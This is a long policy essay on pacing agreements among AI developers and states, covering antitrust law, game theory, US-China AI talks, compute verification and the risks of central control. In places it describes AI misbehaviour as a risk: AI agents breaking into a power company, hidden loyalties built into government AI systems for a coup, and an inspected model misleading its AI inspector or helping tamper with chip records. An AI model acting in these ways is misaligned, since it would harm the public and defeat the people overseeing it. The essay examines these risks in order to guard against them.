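If no regulator makes every developer slow down, the developers might agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, may forbid this. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that authorities could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids led to unsafe work. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

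A developer can lawfully pause on its own, and rivals can share at least some information about dangers. In 2014, US authorities said companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this guidance doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

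The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Dario Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for the safety talks it was already having with Anthropic and Google. The two views are compatible because Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, which seems mostly legal already, while Amodei also wants the industry to slow down together.

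Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption in the annual defence bill. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The exemption would help companies recognise a danger, but it wouldn't let them agree to wait until they had dealt with it. The Senate had still not begun debating the bill in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

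Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and say whether it would sue. Its competition chief, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. But a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers or smaller rivals from suing.

Competition law is much less of an obstacle to a public rule than to a private pact. Rivals may jointly ask a legislature for a law that binds them all, and obeying that law isn't an agreement between them. The law also binds developers that would never have signed a pact. The exemption therefore matters most if the danger is urgent and lawmakers are slow.

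### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Ferguson says that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want barriers that protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

Fixed costs can favour large firms. A $5 million annual audit would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but it would cost one with $50 million 10%. The usual response is to exempt small companies. The main duties in the California and New York laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the audit would cost less than 1% of revenue. But an exempt company might one day build a very dangerous model cheaply.

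It doesn't answer the other half of the objection, about who writes the standards. A company that helps decide what counts as safe gains some influence over when its rivals can release their models. Public officials can write the standards instead, but most of the expertise they need is inside the companies. And if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is right, having fewer competitors could make a crowded race safer. This is a real consideration, but a company hoping to keep out competitors would make the same argument.

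The FRONTIER Act may offer a better test of the companies' motives than their speeches. OpenAI has backed the federal framework that Obernolte developed with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that their draft would have overridden state laws for three years, which could have freed OpenAI from stricter rules in California. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Support for that version would be better evidence that a developer wants all developers restrained, because it would give up the relief from state laws and accept more scrutiny of its own research.

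## Agreements between rival AI developers and states

A strict American law would not stop a Chinese developer from training any model it liked in China. Restraint across borders requires an agreement, and American companies may also want one while Congress debates legislation. The kind of agreement that could work depends on which game, in the game theory sense, the rivals are playing.

### A remedy for each game

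In a stag hunt, each rival would hold back if it were sure that the others would, so a conditional commitment may be enough. With the payoffs used earlier for the AI race (10 for winning, −2 for losing to a safe AI, −90 for a disaster) and a 20% risk of disaster, a rival does better by holding back if it thinks the other is at least 32% likely to do the same. If the risk is 12%, it needs to be 73% sure. This is harder with more rivals, because a developer with four rivals, each 90% likely to keep its word, can be only 66% sure that all four will.

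Conditional promises also fail when two developers each promise to pause only after the other has paused, because neither ever goes first. The water users near Los Angeles avoided this problem because their pact bound everyone at once, as soon as enough of them had signed. Outsiders must also be able to observe whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's policy refers to "strong evidence" that rivals have contained the risk, which leaves Anthropic to decide when the evidence is strong.

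In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance that the other side will keep the pact isn't enough, because each side can gain by cheating on a partner who complies. At a 7% risk of disaster, the cheat gains 3 points. A penalty imposed half the time would have to exceed 6 points to deter it, which is large when winning is worth only 10. But the victim can also punish cheating by racing again. If it discovers the cheating early enough to catch up, both sides end up racing and the cheat loses 2.6 points instead of gaining 3. Even without a fine, cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of early discovery passes about 54%. This deterrent is weak if discovery comes late, since a victim that finds out a year later may be too far behind to threaten a race.

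In a deadlock, by contrast, at least one party doesn't want the pact. Persuasion can change that. Two rivals who put the risk at 2% would rather race, but if new evidence convinced both that it was 7%, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and have a reason to negotiate. The alternative is compulsion. A government can compel companies, but trying to compel another government is very dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter such attempts. States would have to recognise the attempt in time, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

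### What American companies promised

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry then coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, he committed Anthropic to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

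Placing evaluators inside AI companies is a sensible first step. An evaluator inside a company can see whether it has stopped a training run, and rivals need to know that before they will slow down together. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, they found weaknesses that no one could have seen from outside the company.

But having evaluators doesn't slow anyone down, and a company can set terms that make the promise nearly worthless. Evaluators who can't examine unreleased models or publish without permission are of little use to rivals. If the company also chooses and pays them, they have the same conflict of interest as the factory auditors in Gujarat.

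Coordinating the pace of AI development would be a real restraint, but by November the proposal had led mainly to an argument about competition law. The exemption proposed in the Senate wouldn't allow a joint slowdown.

The White House accord of 29 September is broader and weaker. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

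The accord could help a little in a stag hunt if each company learned what the others' auditors had found. It would do very little in a prisoner's dilemma, because it has no penalty and a company could keep every promise in it while racing as fast as before. The federal task force's order to report safety incidents immediately goes further in one respect, because it applies to every AI company, including those that didn't sign the accord.

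### What the United States and China agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The next exchange was due by November. Officials set it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but it is unclear whether it took place.

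A channel between the American and Chinese governments would be useful if, for example, AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. Neither wants a war by mistake, so the situation is close to a stag hunt, and talking helps. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, which makes a denial hard to trust.

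Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country benefits if the other's models are less likely to cause a disaster, so sharing these methods should also be fairly easy to agree on, unless the tests reveal how advanced each side is.

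Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

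VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments left the military understanding out of their written statements. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding goes beyond a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although that statement was in writing.

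Even a precise version would be hard to enforce. Deciding faster is an advantage in battle, so each side is tempted to leave more to machines, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each target in two seconds is technically involved, but no foreign inspector could tell whether he was judging the targets or approving them automatically.

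None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. These restrictions are a form of compulsion, but their purpose is to keep the US ahead, which gives China a reason to hurry. Trump says he opposes any international rule that would "control or stifle" the technology. The US government therefore seems to be in a deadlock over slowing AI down, whatever its companies would prefer, even though it cooperates on avoiding accidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

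### What inspectors could check

A treaty that limited AI development would need something to measure. Most proposals use computing power, because training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use.

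| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | Could they do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use | Mostly |
| Who owns the chips | Sales and customs records, site visits | Partly, because smugglers evade the records |
| Whether a site is training a large model | Power and network meters, logs kept by the chips | Only with the owner's help, and with equipment that needs more testing |
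| Whether training followed agreed rules | Repeating parts of the training and comparing results | Not reliably for the largest models |
| Whether a developer is hiding something | Interviews, protection for whistleblowers | Yes, where staff can speak safely |

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how the harder checks might work. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would record how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat parts of that training to see whether they got the same snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

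Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by examining a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one from that run. But this works only if the owner can't tamper with the snapshots, and it would miss a run that used only unregistered chips.

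*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually check large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways, using security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. It stresses that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of this equipment. So if states signed a treaty tomorrow, they could count data centres fairly well but couldn't prove what was happening inside them.

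The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. A treaty that limits computing power would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to watch more and more ordinary businesses. Such a limit is therefore better suited to a delay of a few years than to a permanent ban.

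### Arms control with and without inspections

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice and were stationed permanently outside one missile factory in each country. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The US later accused Russia of building a new missile that the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019.

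The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992.

The same country kept the treaty that had inspections, at least while the inspections lasted, and broke the treaty that had none. This suggests that inspections help, but missiles are much easier to count than microbes, and governments may accept inspections only when they already intend to comply. AI resembles both cases. A large cluster is as conspicuous as a missile factory, but the chips used to train a dangerous model can also be used to answer customers' questions, just as equipment for growing anthrax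 can be used to make vaccines.

Inspections can also reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that states often reject arms control because any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also help an enemy plan an attack. In 2001 the US rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its drug companies' trade secrets.

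### Why the two powers resist enforceable terms

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, thinks neither the US nor China can currently accept an enforceable AI agreement. The US has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to bind them by treaty. China can't let outsiders examine its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its training methods. Both countries hope AI will give them an advantage no rival could match, and fear the other will gain it first.

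International bodies can't easily break this deadlock. The UN has little enforcement power, and because it works by consensus, its agreements tend to include only what the least willing member will accept. Governments also depend on AI companies for information about the models they would regulate. Chatham House therefore expects serious cooperation only after a crisis makes inaction more damaging than coordination.

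The argument about the US is the weaker of the two. Regulating American companies does not prevent a disaster that starts in a Chinese laboratory, so a president who feared one would have a reason to accept limits on American companies in exchange for limits on Chinese ones. The US could regulate its own makers of CFCs too, yet it still wanted the Montreal Protocol because other countries' emissions were growing. The present administration doesn't seem to fear such a disaster, since it calls AI "almost completely good".

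China's objection is more serious, but it applies less to counting chips and measuring electricity, which don't require access to model weights. Shavit's method could work without showing the weights to foreign inspectors if both sides trusted the computers that did the checking. Nobody has built such computers yet, which is a reason to start building them before inspections become politically possible. The Soviet Union also refused foreign inspectors for decades before accepting them in 1987.

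There is some historical evidence that agreements follow crises. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and banned most nuclear tests the same year. But they had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, so they had drafts to work from. An AI crisis might also move too fast to be useful, since the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it.

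### The danger of central control

An authority that could stop any large training run anywhere would need to know where the computers were and be able to overrule their owners. Whoever controlled it might do things they forbade others to do. Alexander's single gardener has the same problem, which is part of why Ngo thinks coordination needs protection against people who would hijack it.

AI could make such abuse harder to undo. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that people who seize power have always needed others to obey them, and that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him could act without their consent. A few insiders could also build hidden loyalties into systems used across a government, or keep the most capable systems for themselves. All of this is easier if there is only one leading AI project, because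 nobody outside it has comparable systems for detecting or resisting a coup.

Dictators also die eventually, and their successors have often changed course. AI systems that kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes might remove this limit on how long a dictator's policies last. A mistaken policy could last as long as a cruel one, so good intentions at the start wouldn't be enough to prevent lasting harm.

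Sharing control among several parties reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose five states run the authority. If each has a veto, no state can turn the authority against the others, but any state can block action against its own violations. If three votes are enough, a violator can't block action alone, but three states can agree to hold back the other two.

In 1946, the US proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, with no veto over punishing violations. The US would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet government, which had no bomb yet and expected to lose most votes, refused. Rivals find it hard to accept shared control when one is ahead, because the leader keeps its advantage while the controls are being set up.

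People outside an agreement have even less protection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states could keep their nuclear weapons, and the other members promised never to acquire any. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but all of them still have nuclear weapons. The treaty probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states low, so an unequal agreement can still be worth having. But if the US and China decided together who could build advanced AI, other countries might wait as long for their share as non-nuclear states have waited for disarmament.

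A small group could do far more damage from inside a joint project to build AI than from inside an agreement to limit it, because the project would hold the most powerful AI in the world. Inspectors verifying limits can count chips and check training records without owning a powerful model, and several countries can inspect the same site. An expiry date limits how long a bad agreement can last, but it risks losing a good one. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

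### Whether AI could make agreements easier

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggests a less centralised solution in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). The economist Ronald Coase thought that people could negotiate solutions to many harms if negotiating took little time, effort and money. Krier argues that AI could make this possible, because everyone could have an AI agent that negotiated with other people's agents according to its user's preferences. Governments would still define basic rights and enforce the deals.

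This could solve part of the problem of the dye works and its 1,000 downstream households. A deal would gain the households $200 a month in total, but contacting everybody by hand could easily cost more than that. If each household's agent could handle the contact for 2 cents, the total cost would be $20, and the deal would still be worth making.

There would still be free riders. An agent that served its owner well might falsely claim that she didn't mind the dye, so that the other households would pay for treatment. The households could agree that nobody pays unless all 1,000 do, but then one household that really didn't mind could block the deal. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when people know only what a shared benefit is worth to themselves and are free to refuse, the chance of a successful deal can fall towards zero as the group grows. This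 result holds however easy it is to negotiate. Agents that could prove what their owners really wanted would help, but many people wouldn't want an agent that couldn't keep their wishes private.

Easier bargaining would help even less with the AI race, because the handful of companies and two main governments involved can already negotiate. They lack a way to check each other's promises, and AI might help more with that. Two governments could let an AI inspector examine a developer's models and training records inside a sealed computer. The inspector would report only whether the developer had kept to the agreed limit, and the governments would then erase the inspector. That would address much of China's objection to showing its weights to outsiders.

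Both governments would have to trust the inspector, though, and whoever built it might have hidden a flaw in it. If each government used its own inspector and a developer had to satisfy both, either government could have its inspector report false violations. The model being inspected might also be more capable than the inspector and able to mislead it. Better AI helps cheats as well as inspectors, for example by finding ways to tamper with the chips' records.

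AI that both sides could trust to inspect the most advanced models may arrive only after years of the development that a treaty is meant to slow. Until then, agreements will probably have to rely on power meters, chip records and employees willing to report what they see.
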